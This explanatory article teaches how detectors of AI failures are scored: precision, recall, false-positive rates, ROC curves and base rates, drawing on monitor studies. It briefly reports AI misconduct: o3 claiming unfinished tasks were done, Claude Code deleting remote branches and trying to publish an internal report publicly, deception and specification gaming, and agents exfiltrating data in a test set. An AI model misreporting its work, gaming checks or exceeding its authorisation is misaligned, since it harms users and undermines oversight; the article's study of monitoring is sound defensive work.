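# Precision, recall and false alarms in detectors of AI failures

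## What a monitor decides and how its errors are counted

A monitor, or detector, is a separate system that reads an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal computations and decides whether to raise an alarm. Companies attach monitors to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, because training a model to refuse bad requests does not always work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this reason for the monitors they built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the monitors Google then deployed in its public Gemini products.

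When an alarm goes off, the operator can block an action, end the session or hand the case to a person. The monitor will raise some false alarms and miss some failures. There are several ways to count these errors, and the same monitor can look excellent by one count and mediocre by another.

Below, a run is one request and everything the model does in response to it, and a failure is any event the monitor should catch.

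### From a run to a score, and from a score to an alarm

Operators look for different kinds of failure. One is a false claim that a task is done. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, states that its predecessor o3 sometimes reported completing tasks it had not completed. Another failure is a harmful answer, such as working instructions for breaking into a network.

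Models that operate software can also take actions that nobody authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several by Claude Code, a tool that lets the company's Claude model edit files and run commands for a programmer. In one case, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and Claude issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another case, from inside the company. After an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and the monitor blocked the attempt.

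A monitor may read the user's prompt, the model's answer, its actions, or its chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. More material does not always help. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code sees only the user's messages and the commands Claude wants to run. The company removed Claude's own prose so that the model could not persuade the monitor to approve something, and performance on its test set of unauthorised actions dropped when it restored the prose and the results of earlier commands. OpenAI, by contrast, compared monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final outputs, or everything, and those that saw the chain of thought did substantially better than those that did not. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also supports reading the reasoning. The two companies tested different monitors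 on different failures, so neither result shows what monitors in general should read.

A monitor can also read activations, the numbers that the model computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word). A small classifier that does this is a probe. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues describe works as follows. For each of the n tokens in a prompt, the model produces a list of numbers x. The probe multiplies each list by a list of weights w, learned from labelled examples, and averages the results:

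score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The probe then adds a constant, maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and fires if that value exceeds a threshold τ. This takes very little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag conversations that might lead to significant harm. They found that the probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models while using six orders of magnitude less computation.

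A language model can also serve as a monitor, and can give a score if prompted for one. When Anthropic studied past Claude Code sessions, it had a model grade each one for severity of harm from 0 (a reversible slip on the user's own machine) to 10 (irreversible harm to the whole company). It counted grades of 7 or more as harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database, so 7 is a threshold in the same sense as τ. Some language-model monitors return only a yes or no, as the Gemini models did when Kramár and colleagues prompted them to classify requests. Such a monitor has no threshold to adjust, so an operator who wants it to be more or less cautious must reword its instructions.

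### Four outcomes and four rates

Suppose we know that 50 of 1,000 runs are failures and the other 950 are harmless. A monitor raises an alarm on 90 of the 1,000 runs, and 45 of those 90 are failures. Each run then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether it is a failure and whether the monitor raised an alarm.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 45 true positives (TP) | 5 false negatives (FN) | 50 |
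| Harmless run | 45 false positives (FP) | 905 true negatives (TN) | 950 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

"Positive" is the statistician's word for the thing a test looks for, so here a positive is bad news. A false negative is a missed failure and a false positive is a false alarm. Four rates follow from the boxes:

- Recall is the share of failures that raise an alarm: TP / (TP + FN) = 45/50 = 90%. Other names for it are true-positive rate, sensitivity and power.
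- The miss rate is the share of failures that raise no alarm: FN / (TP + FN) = 5/50 = 10%. It always equals one minus recall, and many papers call it the false-negative rate.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless runs that raise an alarm: FP / (FP + TN) = 45/950 = 4.7%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures: TP / (TP + FP) = 45/90 = 50%.

The last two rates both depend on the same 45 false alarms, but they have different denominators. The FPR divides the false alarms by the 950 harmless runs, while precision depends on their share of the 90 alarms. So fewer than 5% of harmless runs set off this monitor, yet half of its alarms are false. Anyone who concludes from a 4.7% FPR that about 95% of alarms are right has confused the two denominators, a mistake that becomes more serious as failures become rarer.

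Accuracy, the share of all runs that the monitor classifies correctly, is of little use here. This monitor gets 950 of 1,000 runs right, or 95%, but so would one that never raises an alarm.

Published results often give only two of the four rates, and it matters which two. Anthropic reports an FPR of 0.4% on 10,000 real commands from its employees' sessions and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real unauthorised actions that it had collected separately. Anthropic acknowledges that 52 cases is a small sample. Because the harmless and harmful cases come from separate collections, a reader cannot calculate precision from these two rates without also knowing the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are failures.

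OpenAI instead reports precision and recall for a monitor that reads the chain of thought for signs of deception. It estimated a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% on a set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. The FPR can't be calculated from these figures alone, because it also depends on the share of conversations that are deceptive. It would be about 20% if half of them were deceptive, and about 1% if one in twenty were.

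Some tests can measure recall but not false alarms. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one of the permission prompts each tester saw with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands, a recall of 13.6%. The monitor, given the same commands, blocked 937, a recall of 89%. All the commands were dangerous, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the testers or the monitor would block a safe one.

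An FPR also depends on which harmless cases are in the test set. Kramár and colleagues measured it separately for several kinds. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a monitor, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of what they call hard negatives. These are legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a well-known data breach happened. A single FPR for the whole test set averages these rates, weighted by how many prompts of each kind the set contains.

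Finally, an error rate depends on its alarm unit, which is what counts as one case (a token, a command, a conversation or a whole task). Anthropic's 0.4% is a rate per command, and a long session contains many commands. Rates with different alarm units are not comparable.

### What happens when the threshold moves

All four rates are calculated at a particular threshold. When the threshold is lowered, every run that scored above the old threshold still scores above the new one, so the counts of true and false positives can only grow or stay the same. Recall and FPR divide these counts by the number of failures and the number of harmless runs, respectively. Those numbers do not change, so neither rate can fall.

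Precision obeys no such rule, since its denominator is the number of alarms, which grows too. Here is how the monitor in the example might behave as its operator lowers the threshold step by step:

| Threshold | True alarms | False alarms | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above every score | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Original | 45 | 45 | 90% | 4.7% | 50% |
| Slightly lower | 48 | 46 | 96% | 4.8% | 51% |
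| Much lower | 49 | 101 | 98% | 10.6% | 33% |
| Below every score | 50 | 950 | 100% | 100% | 5% |

Lowering the threshold slightly from its original value first adds four alarms, three of them correct, and raises precision a little. Precision rises when the newly flagged runs contain a larger share of failures than the runs already flagged, and falls when the share is smaller. The share is usually smaller, because a useful score puts most failures near the top, and each further step down flags runs that are more often harmless.

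The first and last rows also show that a monitor can easily eliminate either kind of error alone, without examining the runs. It can flag every run, which gives a miss rate of zero, or flag none, which gives an FPR of zero.

A monitor catches every failure without a false alarm only if its miss rate and FPR are both zero at the same threshold. Anthropic writes of its own two metrics, "A perfect classifier would score zero on both." This requires every failure to score higher than every harmless run, so that a threshold can separate them. If even one harmless run scores as high as the lowest-scoring failure, the operator must either miss that failure or accept that false alarm.

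### The ROC curve and the area under it

A monitor's recall and FPR at one threshold make up an operating point. Plotting the operating points for all thresholds, with FPR on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a method radar engineers developed during the Second World War. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. It never turns downwards, because lowering the threshold can only add flags. A monitor that assigned scores at random would trace the diagonal on average. An ideal monitor would reach the top left corner, where recall is 100% and FPR is zero.

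Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it, or AUROC. The area has a second meaning that is easier to work with. Draw one failure and one harmless run at random. The AUROC is the probability that the failure has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(failure scores higher) + ½ P(equal scores)

Suppose two failures have scores of 8 and 5, and three harmless runs have scores of 6, 5 and 1, which makes six pairs. The failure with score 8 outscores all three harmless runs. The failure with score 5 scores below the 6, ties with the 5 and outscores the 1. Counting the tie as half, the total is 4.5 out of 6, or an AUROC of 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. An AUROC of exactly 1 means that every failure in the test set outscored every harmless run, which is the ideal described above for those cases.

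A monitor with an AUROC only slightly below 1 can still miss many of the cases it is meant to catch. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor that combined activations with the visible text on a benchmark of high-stakes prompts. Its AUROC was 0.957, but at a threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught only 64% of the prompts it was meant to catch. The AUROC averages over all pairs of cases, and so over many thresholds that no operator would choose, whereas an alarm system runs at one threshold. The AUROC is still useful for comparing scores before anyone has picked a threshold.

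### A running example: one million runs a day

A monitor on a popular product checks far more runs than the thousand above, and ideally a much smaller share of them are failures. The calculations in later sections use one invented case, in which a model handles one million runs a day, of which 100 are failures and 999,900 are harmless. The base rate is 0.01%, or one run in 10,000.

The monitor gives each run one score, and alarms are counted per run. The scores for harmless runs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. The scores for failures follow a bell curve of the same width with a mean of 3. The operator can set the alarm threshold at any score.

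The example uses bell-curve scores and a known number of failures for the day so that the consequences of each threshold can be calculated. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and real operators don't know the day's number of failures in advance.

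## Why catching more failures brings more false alarms

Lowering a monitor's threshold never reduces its false alarms. The number it adds depends on how much the scores of failures and harmless runs overlap. In the million-run example, we know both bell curves, so we can calculate how many more false alarms come with each extra failure caught.

### The million-run example, threshold by threshold

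At a threshold t, the FPR is the share of the harmless curve that lies above t, and recall is the share of the failure curve that lies above t. If Φ(z) stands for the share of a standard bell curve below z, then

FPR = 1 − Φ(t)

recall = 1 − Φ(t − 3)

There are 100 failures a day, so recall in percent is also the average number caught.

| Threshold | Recall | FPR | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
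| 3.72 | 24% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3.09 | 46% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 2.33 | 75% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% | 66,800 |
| 0.67 | 99% | 25% | 250,000 |
| −0.09 | 99.9% | 54% | 536,000 |

Even with an AUROC of 0.983, close to the perfect score of 1, this monitor will miss more than half of the failures if its operator can handle only 1,000 false alarms a day. Catching 99 in 100 failures would produce a quarter of a million false alarms a day.

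The number of false alarms per extra failure caught also rises steeply as the threshold falls. Lowering the threshold from 3.72 to 3.09 catches about 23 more failures and adds 900 false alarms, or roughly 40 for each extra failure. Lowering it from 2.33 to 0.67 catches 24 more, with about 10,000 false alarms for each. The last step in the table adds about 286,000 false alarms and catches about one more failure. At a threshold of 0.67, recall is 99%, but if the scores are independent, the chance of catching all 100 of the day's failures is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

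At a given FPR, a real detector can have lower recall than bell curves would predict. Two bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC as Gao's monitor would give a recall of about 78% at an FPR of 5%, but Gao measured 64%.

### The best possible ranking

Perhaps a cleverer rule could do better with the same scores, for instance by flagging certain bands of scores and skipping others. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson settled this question in 1933. Their answer rests on the likelihood ratio, which compares how common a piece of evidence x is among failures with how common it is among harmless cases:

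L(x) = f₁(x) / f₀(x)

Here f₁ is the distribution of the evidence among failures and f₀ is its distribution among harmless runs. Bates and Torres (2024), in lecture notes for the course *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics*, use the same two bell curves as the example here and get L(x) = exp(3x − 4.5). Relative to the size of each group, a score of 3 is 90 times as common among failures as among harmless runs, a score of 1.5 is equally common in both, and a score of 0 is 90 times as common among harmless runs.

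The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that, for any FPR an operator is willing to accept, no rule has a higher recall than the one that flags every case whose likelihood ratio exceeds some cut-off λ. The proof compares this rule with a rival. Let A be the set of cases that the likelihood-ratio rule flags, with λ chosen so that its FPR equals the accepted level. Let B be the set that the rival flags, with an FPR no higher than that. Cases in both sets add equally to both recalls, so only the rest matter:

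1. Every case that is only in A has a ratio above λ. The share of all failures found there is therefore at least λ times the share of all harmless cases found there.
2. Every case that is only in B has a ratio of λ or less. The share of failures there is at most λ times the share of harmless cases.
3. Since B has no higher an FPR than A, the part only in B holds no larger a share of the harmless cases than the part only in A.

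Chaining these gives

failures only in A ≥ λ × harmless only in A ≥ λ × harmless only in B ≥ failures only in B

so the rival's recall cannot be higher.

In the running example, the likelihood ratio rises with the score, so no other rule based on these scores catches more failures at a given FPR than a threshold on the score. At an FPR of 5%, the threshold is 1.645 and recall is 91%. An operator who weights each kind of error by how bad it is would also use a threshold on the likelihood ratio, though usually a different one.

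Where many cases share the same ratio, the operator may have to flag a random fraction of them to hit the accepted FPR exactly. An operator can also choose at random between two rules, as Mullhaupt and Peng (2025) describe in *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences*. Using one rule for a random half of the runs and the other for the rest gives error rates halfway between those of the two rules. The best attainable ROC curve therefore never falls below a straight line between any two of its points.

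Applying the lemma exactly requires knowing f₁ and f₀, which nobody knows for a real language model. A trained monitor's score only approximates the likelihood ratio of the material it reads. Better training can bring the approximation closer, but once the monitor ranks cases by the true ratio, only different evidence can improve the monitor further.

### How overlap limits both rates at once

A useful monitor has high recall and a low FPR, so one measure of its quality is the gap between them. For any set of cases B that a monitor might flag,

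recall − FPR = P₁(B) − P₀(B)

where P₁(B) is the share of failures in B and P₀(B) is the share of harmless cases in B. Statisticians call the largest value this gap can take, over all possible sets B, the total variation distance between the two distributions. To reach it, the monitor should flag every score that is more common among failures than among harmless runs. Adding any other score would raise the FPR by at least as much as recall, and leaving out one of these would lower recall by more than the FPR.

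In the running example, scores above 1.5 meet this condition. The gap there is 93.3% − 6.7%, which gives a total variation distance of 0.866. Since the miss rate is one minus recall, the same result can be written as a limit on the two errors together:

FPR + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

Here the right-hand side is 0.134. The monitor reaches this minimum at a threshold of 1.5, where it misses 6.7% of failures and raises false alarms on 6.7% of non-failures. Every other threshold gives a larger sum of the two error rates.

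Both errors can be zero only if the total variation distance is 1, which means that no score occurs in both groups. Two bell curves always overlap, however far apart they are, so no threshold in the example removes both errors. A small test set can hide this overlap by giving a measured AUROC of 1.

Total variation distance weighs the two error rates equally, so it is a poor guide to performance at a very low FPR. A second monitor would have the same distance as the one in the running example, 0.866, if 86.6% of failures carried a mark that no harmless run has and the rest looked exactly like harmless runs. It would catch 86.6% of failures with no false alarms, while the monitor in the running example catches 24% at an FPR of 0.01%. Mullhaupt and Peng show that a family of similar distances, each weighting false alarms differently, traces out the entire best possible curve.

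### Where the overlap comes from

Some failures differ from harmless runs only in facts the monitor does not have. For example, Claude's attempt to delete remote branches was a failure only if the user had not meant to include them. If the user's words fit either reading, the monitor gets the same evidence whichever one the user meant. It can flag all such runs, none of them, or a random share, but any increase in recall on the failures raises the false positive rate on the matching harmless runs by the same amount.

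Ordinary variation in a model's behaviour can also hide a failure. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) considers monitors that look for leaks between customers who share a system. A natural test replays a request with only the other customer's input changed, and blocks the answer if it differs. If two clean replays differ with probability δ, this test has a false positive rate of exactly δ. A language model that samples its words at random seldom writes the same answer twice, so δ is close to 1 and the test blocks nearly everything. If every answer that could follow a leak could also occur without one, no finite number of replays can make the verdict certain.

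Other harmless runs share the features that make failures recognisable, as did the hard negatives that Gemini 2.5 Flash mistook for attacks. Exact rules also raise false alarms when harmless work breaks them. *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents built from eight rules in formal logic. Its developers had to drop two of the rules because each raised alarms on more than 5% of harmless tasks. Dropping them lowered the highest recall the monitor could reach by about 20 to 28 percentage points.

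A vague definition of failure creates another kind of overlap, because people disagree about which group a case belongs to. Suppose a model writes code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. It may have exploited the tests deliberately, or it may have tried to solve the problem and failed. If the definition covers only the deliberate cases, reviewers will label similar runs differently, and no monitor can match all their labels.

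Labelling mistakes produce an overlap that exists only in the data. If 1% of the runs labelled harmless are really failures, a perfect monitor would flag them and appear to have an FPR of 1%. This limits how well any monitor can score in a test. The same mistakes in training data can also make the monitor worse.

### A different threshold or a better monitor

A monitor stays on the same ROC curve when its threshold changes, but better evidence or a better scoring method gives it a better curve. Suppose a new monitor in the running example raises the average score of failures from 3 to 4, so that the two groups are further apart.

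| FPR | Recall with failures averaging 3 | Recall with failures averaging 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 24% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 46% | 82% |
| 1% | 75% | 95% |

The new monitor catches more failures at every FPR. It can also match the old monitor's recall with fewer false alarms. At 99% recall, the FPR is now about 5% instead of 25%. Catching more failures with the new monitor still means accepting more false alarms.

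This distinction matters for reading results from real monitors, which usually appear as single operating points. Yang, Hu and colleagues collected many such points in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (January 2026). They paired a misbehaving response with a harmless one for each of 1,505 tasks, making 3,010 test cases, and had 22 language models judge whether each response contained misbehaviour.

The cases cover three kinds of failure. The largest group contains harmful answers and insecure code. Another contains answers in which a model followed a misleading hint. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint and wrongly with it, which excluded ordinary mistakes. The third group contains specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal terms of a task or its scoring but not its purpose. In one setup, the prompt stated that the system would accept the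 model's own report on whether the tests had passed. A response entered the set only if two experts agreed that it was gaming, so the benchmark leaves out many of the borderline cases that a deployed monitor would encounter.

Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and false positive rates varied about as widely. Models with low miss rates tended to have high false positive rates, with a correlation of −0.54. If the models had differed only in how readily they raised an alarm, they would all have lain on one curve and the correlation would probably have been stronger, but some were also better monitors than others. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast were among the few that no other model beat on both error rates.

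Yang and colleagues also varied the instructions for some monitors, asking for only a yes or no, asking for quotes as evidence of any misbehaviour, or giving labelled examples first. Each cell below gives the miss rate, then the FPR.

| Monitor | Yes or no | Quoted evidence | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36%, 32% | 25%, 50% | 18%, 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17%, 41% | 13%, 53% | 22%, 35% |
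| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15%, 36% | 7%, 58% | 11%, 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30%, 39% | 20%, 36% | 30%, 29% |

Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for evidence halved its miss rate but raised its false positive rate (FPR) from 36% to 58%. The gap between recall and FPR shrank from 49 percentage points to 35. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 changed in the same way, but less sharply. Qwen3-14B was the exception, as both of its error rates fell. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting mainly shifts the operating point, which fits most of the results in the table but not those for Qwen3-14B.

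Training can improve a monitor's curve for one kind of failure but only move its operating point along the curve for another. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of secure and insecure code. On new code of the same kind, its miss rate fell from 15% to 0.3% and its FPR from 40% to 3%, so the monitor clearly improved. On specification gaming in code, the FPR fell from 47% to 1%, but the miss rate rose from 43% to 90%. Recall exceeded the FPR by about 10 points before training and 9 points after it. Both results could lie on a single curve, so training may have raised the model's threshold for flagging gaming without making it any better at recognising it.

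These FPRs are not estimates for ordinary use. The harmless responses answer the same requests as the misbehaving ones, and the researchers designed many of those requests to provoke misbehaviour, so these responses are harder to recognise as harmless than everyday ones. Yang and colleagues also chose mostly models that cost under $10 per million output tokens, and several are now well behind the best available.

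### When zero errors are possible

A monitor can avoid both missed failures and false alarms if the failure is exactly defined and the monitor can check for it directly. For example, an operator might forbid an agent to run any command on a fixed list. A monitor that can see and block every command before it runs only has to compare each command with the list. It doesn't need to score commands, so there is no range of scores where allowed and forbidden commands overlap.

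*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a filter that reads a model's output before anyone uses it, where the model can produce every finite string of text. The paper proves that a filter can block every output that breaks a rule and pass every other output if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly answers whether a given output breaks it. A ban on certain phrasings is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is generally not.

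The obstacle for programs is Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no single algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The theorem applies even to simple properties. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of whether a program adds one to every number it receives.

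*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that watching a program will eventually catch any violation of a ban, but cannot clear every safe program for good. Its example is a program that must never "open the safe", which stands for any forbidden action. The program searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. It is safe exactly if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Anyone who sees the program open the safe has proof of a violation, but watching a million harmless steps doesn't prove that the next one will be harmless.

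Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes that it may still be possible to find the answer for a particular program. For example, a developer can prove that a program never deletes a file if it contains no instruction that could do so. The theorem therefore does not imply that every monitor of an AI model must make errors.

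The theorem also concerns everything a program might ever do, whereas a monitor often needs to judge only what a model did in one finished run. The record of that run is finite, so the monitor can check it for a forbidden command in a single pass. Pérez-Acle proves that with a time limit every rule becomes checkable, though in the worst case the checker has to run the program for nearly the whole limit. A monitor that reads the record of a finished run doesn't have to do this, because the run has already happened. But if the model has left behind a program for later use, the monitor faces the same difficulty again, because the record doesn't show what that program will do.

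Undecidability doesn't determine a detector's error rate either. Amer and colleagues prove that any filter for an undecidable rule gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs, but those outputs may be so rare in practice that the filter almost never errs. In Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction came from programs built to exploit it and was not typical of the rest. Overlapping evidence is therefore a far more likely explanation than undecidability for the high error rates in AutoMonitor-Bench.

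An exact rule may also fail to capture what the operator wants. A ban on uploading files to public sites would have stopped Claude from publishing the internal report, but even if the monitor enforced it without error, it would also stop a programmer who asked Claude to publish an open-source project. If the operator bans only unauthorised uploads, the monitor has to judge what the user authorised, and some authorised uploads will again look like unauthorised ones.

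### A checksum that fell short of its target

Arithmetic seems like the ideal case for an error-free monitor, since a calculation is either right or wrong. Processors occasionally return wrong results without any sign of an error. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) tested a way to detect these errors in matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a language model's computation.

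Suppose a processor multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, to produce a third, C. The checksum adds up each row of C. It then finds what those sums should be with a shorter calculation, which adds up each row of B and multiplies A by the results. If C is correct, the two sets of sums agree in exact arithmetic. Computers make no rounding errors with whole numbers, so a correct whole-number multiplication never raises a false alarm.

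Language models mostly use rounded numbers, however. Khosla studied bfloat16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits, with only seven for its digits. Rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even when the processor works perfectly, so the monitor needs a threshold. The usual formula for choosing one doesn't work at this precision.

Before collecting any data, Khosla published a target for the checksum, which was to catch at least 90% of single-bit errors in the exponent with an FPR below one in a million multiplications. To set the threshold, Khosla ran 20,000 correct multiplications, which gave about 80 million row discrepancies. Khosla fitted a statistical model to the largest discrepancies and extrapolated to the required FPR, then flipped bits in the results of multiplications to imitate faults.

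The checksum caught 304 of 400 exponent errors, or 76%. How well it did depended on which bit had changed.

| Flipped bit | Caught |
|---|---|
| Upper half of the exponent | 166 of 200 |
| Lower half of the exponent | 138 of 200 |
| Sign | 156 of 200 |
| Upper digits | 10 of 200 |
| Lowest digits | 0 of 200 |

Flipping two or four of the lowest digits at once did not make the errors detectable, and the checksum caught none of 600 such cases. Their discrepancies were at most 83% of the largest Khosla had seen in a pilot run of 2,000 correct multiplications. To catch them, the operator would have to lower the threshold into the range of discrepancies that rounding alone produces in correct multiplications.

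Khosla also scored the exponent errors against a lower threshold, the largest discrepancy in a batch of 500 correct multiplications. Recall rose only to 80%, still short of the target, and this threshold gave no assurance that the FPR was near one in a million.

Even the 76% figure may overstate the checksum's performance, because the FPR is extrapolated far beyond the data. The largest discrepancy in the pilot run was slightly above the final threshold, so at least one of those 2,000 correct multiplications would have raised a false alarm. If the FPR were really one in a million, the chance of that would be about 0.2%. A stricter threshold would reduce the FPR but could only lower recall further.

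Khosla had more success by changing the score. An earlier version added up all the row sums and compared the two totals, which let small errors disappear among thousands of correct rows. It caught 179 of 400 exponent errors and missed every sign error. Comparing the rows one by one caught about three quarters of the exponent errors and most of the sign errors.

The faults in this experiment were artificial, and all the tests ran on one type of graphics processor. Real hardware faults were also hard to detect in a 2025 study that Khosla cites. Ma and colleagues tried a checksum on 15 faulty production machines, using a more precise number format, and it missed the errors on 14. They attributed the misses to errors small enough to be mistaken for rounding.

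## Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

A monitor's precision is the probability that an alarm is real, and it depends on how common failures are as well as on the monitor's error rates. When failures are rare, false alarms on even a small share of harmless runs can outnumber all the failures.

### From the base rate to precision

Suppose a monitor checks N runs, and let π stand for the base rate. Of the πN failures, the monitor flags a share equal to its recall. Of the (1 − π)N harmless runs, it flags a share equal to its FPR. Precision is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels out:

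precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

This is a case of Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given a failure into the probability of a failure given an alarm.

In the million-run example, π is 0.0001. At an FPR of 1%, recall is about 75%, so precision is 0.000075 / (0.000075 + 0.009999), or 0.7%. The table gives the results for stricter and looser thresholds.

| FPR | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
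|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 24 | 100 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 46 | 1,000 | 4.4% |
| 1% | 75 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 6.7% | 93 | 66,800 | 0.14% |

Even at the strictest of these thresholds, where the monitor misses three quarters of the failures, four alarms in five are false.

In the earlier thousand-run example, one run in 20 was a failure, and the monitor had a recall of 90%, an FPR of 4.7% and a precision of 50%. If one run in 10,000 were a failure and the recall and FPR stayed the same, precision would be 0.19%, so about one alarm in 530 would be real.

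Written with odds, the formula becomes a single multiplication:

odds that an alarm is real = odds that any run is a failure × recall / FPR

In the million-run example, at an FPR of 1%, an alarm multiplies the odds that a run failed by 75, from 1:9,999 to about 1:133. An alarm therefore carries a lot of information even though it is probably false. An operator who could check all of the roughly 10,000 flagged runs would find three quarters of the day's failures in about 1% of the traffic.

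An operator learns less from the absence of an alarm than the low failure rate among unflagged runs suggests. At the same threshold, about one unflagged run in 40,000 is a failure, but failures are so rare that 99.99% of unflagged runs would be harmless even if the monitor never raised an alarm.

### How low the false-positive rate must be

An operator can also start from a wanted precision and solve for the FPR:

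FPR = π × recall × (1 − precision) / ((1 − π) × precision)

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a recall of 90%, half of the alarms are real only if the FPR is about 0.009%. These are the highest FPRs that would do at other base rates, again with a recall of 90%:

| Base rate | Half of alarms real | Nine in ten alarms real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
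| 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.001% |

The monitor in the million-run example cannot reach 90% recall at an FPR of 0.009%. Its operator could still get 50% precision by raising the threshold to about 4.25, but the monitor would then catch only about 11 of the day's 100 failures and raise about 11 false alarms.

Better recall improves precision only slightly here. If the monitor caught every failure at an FPR of 1%, its precision would rise only from 0.7% to 1.0%. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% while keeping recall at 75% would raise precision to 7%.

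When false alarms far outnumber true ones, precision is roughly π × recall / FPR, where π is the base rate. If the estimate of the base rate is wrong by some factor, the estimate of precision will be wrong by about the same factor. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code has a recall of 83% and an FPR of 0.4% per command. About 17% of its alarms would be real if one command in 1,000 were unauthorised, but only 2% if one in 10,000 were.

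### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before anyone monitored language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied Bayes' rule to programs that search a network's logs for signs of a break-in. He expanded the argument a year later in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

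Axelsson introduces the base-rate fallacy with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive by mistake greatly outnumber the sick. People who guess near 99% are ignoring the base rate, which is how common the disease is.

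Axelsson then imagines a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. Two attacks a day, each leaving traces in ten records, would account for 20 of those records, a base rate of 0.002%. He treats every ten records as one event, so a detector must classify 100,000 events a day, two of which are attacks.

With an FPR of 1 in 100,000, the detector raises about one false alarm a day. If it catches both of the day's attacks, two thirds of its alarms are real. If its recall is a more realistic 70%, that share falls only to 58%. An FPR of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day against at most two real ones, a precision of about 2%. Axelsson expected the site's security officer to start ignoring the alarms well before precision fell that low.

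Several detectors that others had tested by then had FPRs ten to a thousand times higher than this target. Systems that flagged unusual behaviour were the furthest from it. Some other detectors came close to the target, including the best system in an evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA. Axelsson was cautious about that result because the DARPA test used simulated traffic and the harmless traffic, unlike the attacks, apparently did not vary between training and testing.

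Axelsson concluded that one should judge false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, rather than the number of harmless events. The target FPR of 1 in 100,000 depends on his guess of two attacks a day, and he called his probabilities subjective. With 200 attacks a day, an FPR about a hundred times higher would give the same precision. But he expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would log more harmless activity and attacks were unlikely to increase as quickly.

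### From 94% precision to under 2%

Tests of monitors for AI agents usually contain far more failures than ordinary use does, which makes precision look better. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 9,429 runs by coding agents, some of which break the limits of their task, for example by stealing data, deleting databases or installing hidden backdoors. They had language models write the runs from 127 incident patterns drawn from their own work with deployed agents, catalogues of attack techniques and reports of AI failures.

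They tested the monitors on 216 of these runs, drawn from incident patterns they had kept out of development. Half contained a violation, and the other half completed the same kinds of task properly. Each monitor read a run one step at a time and could raise an alarm before the agent carried out the step.

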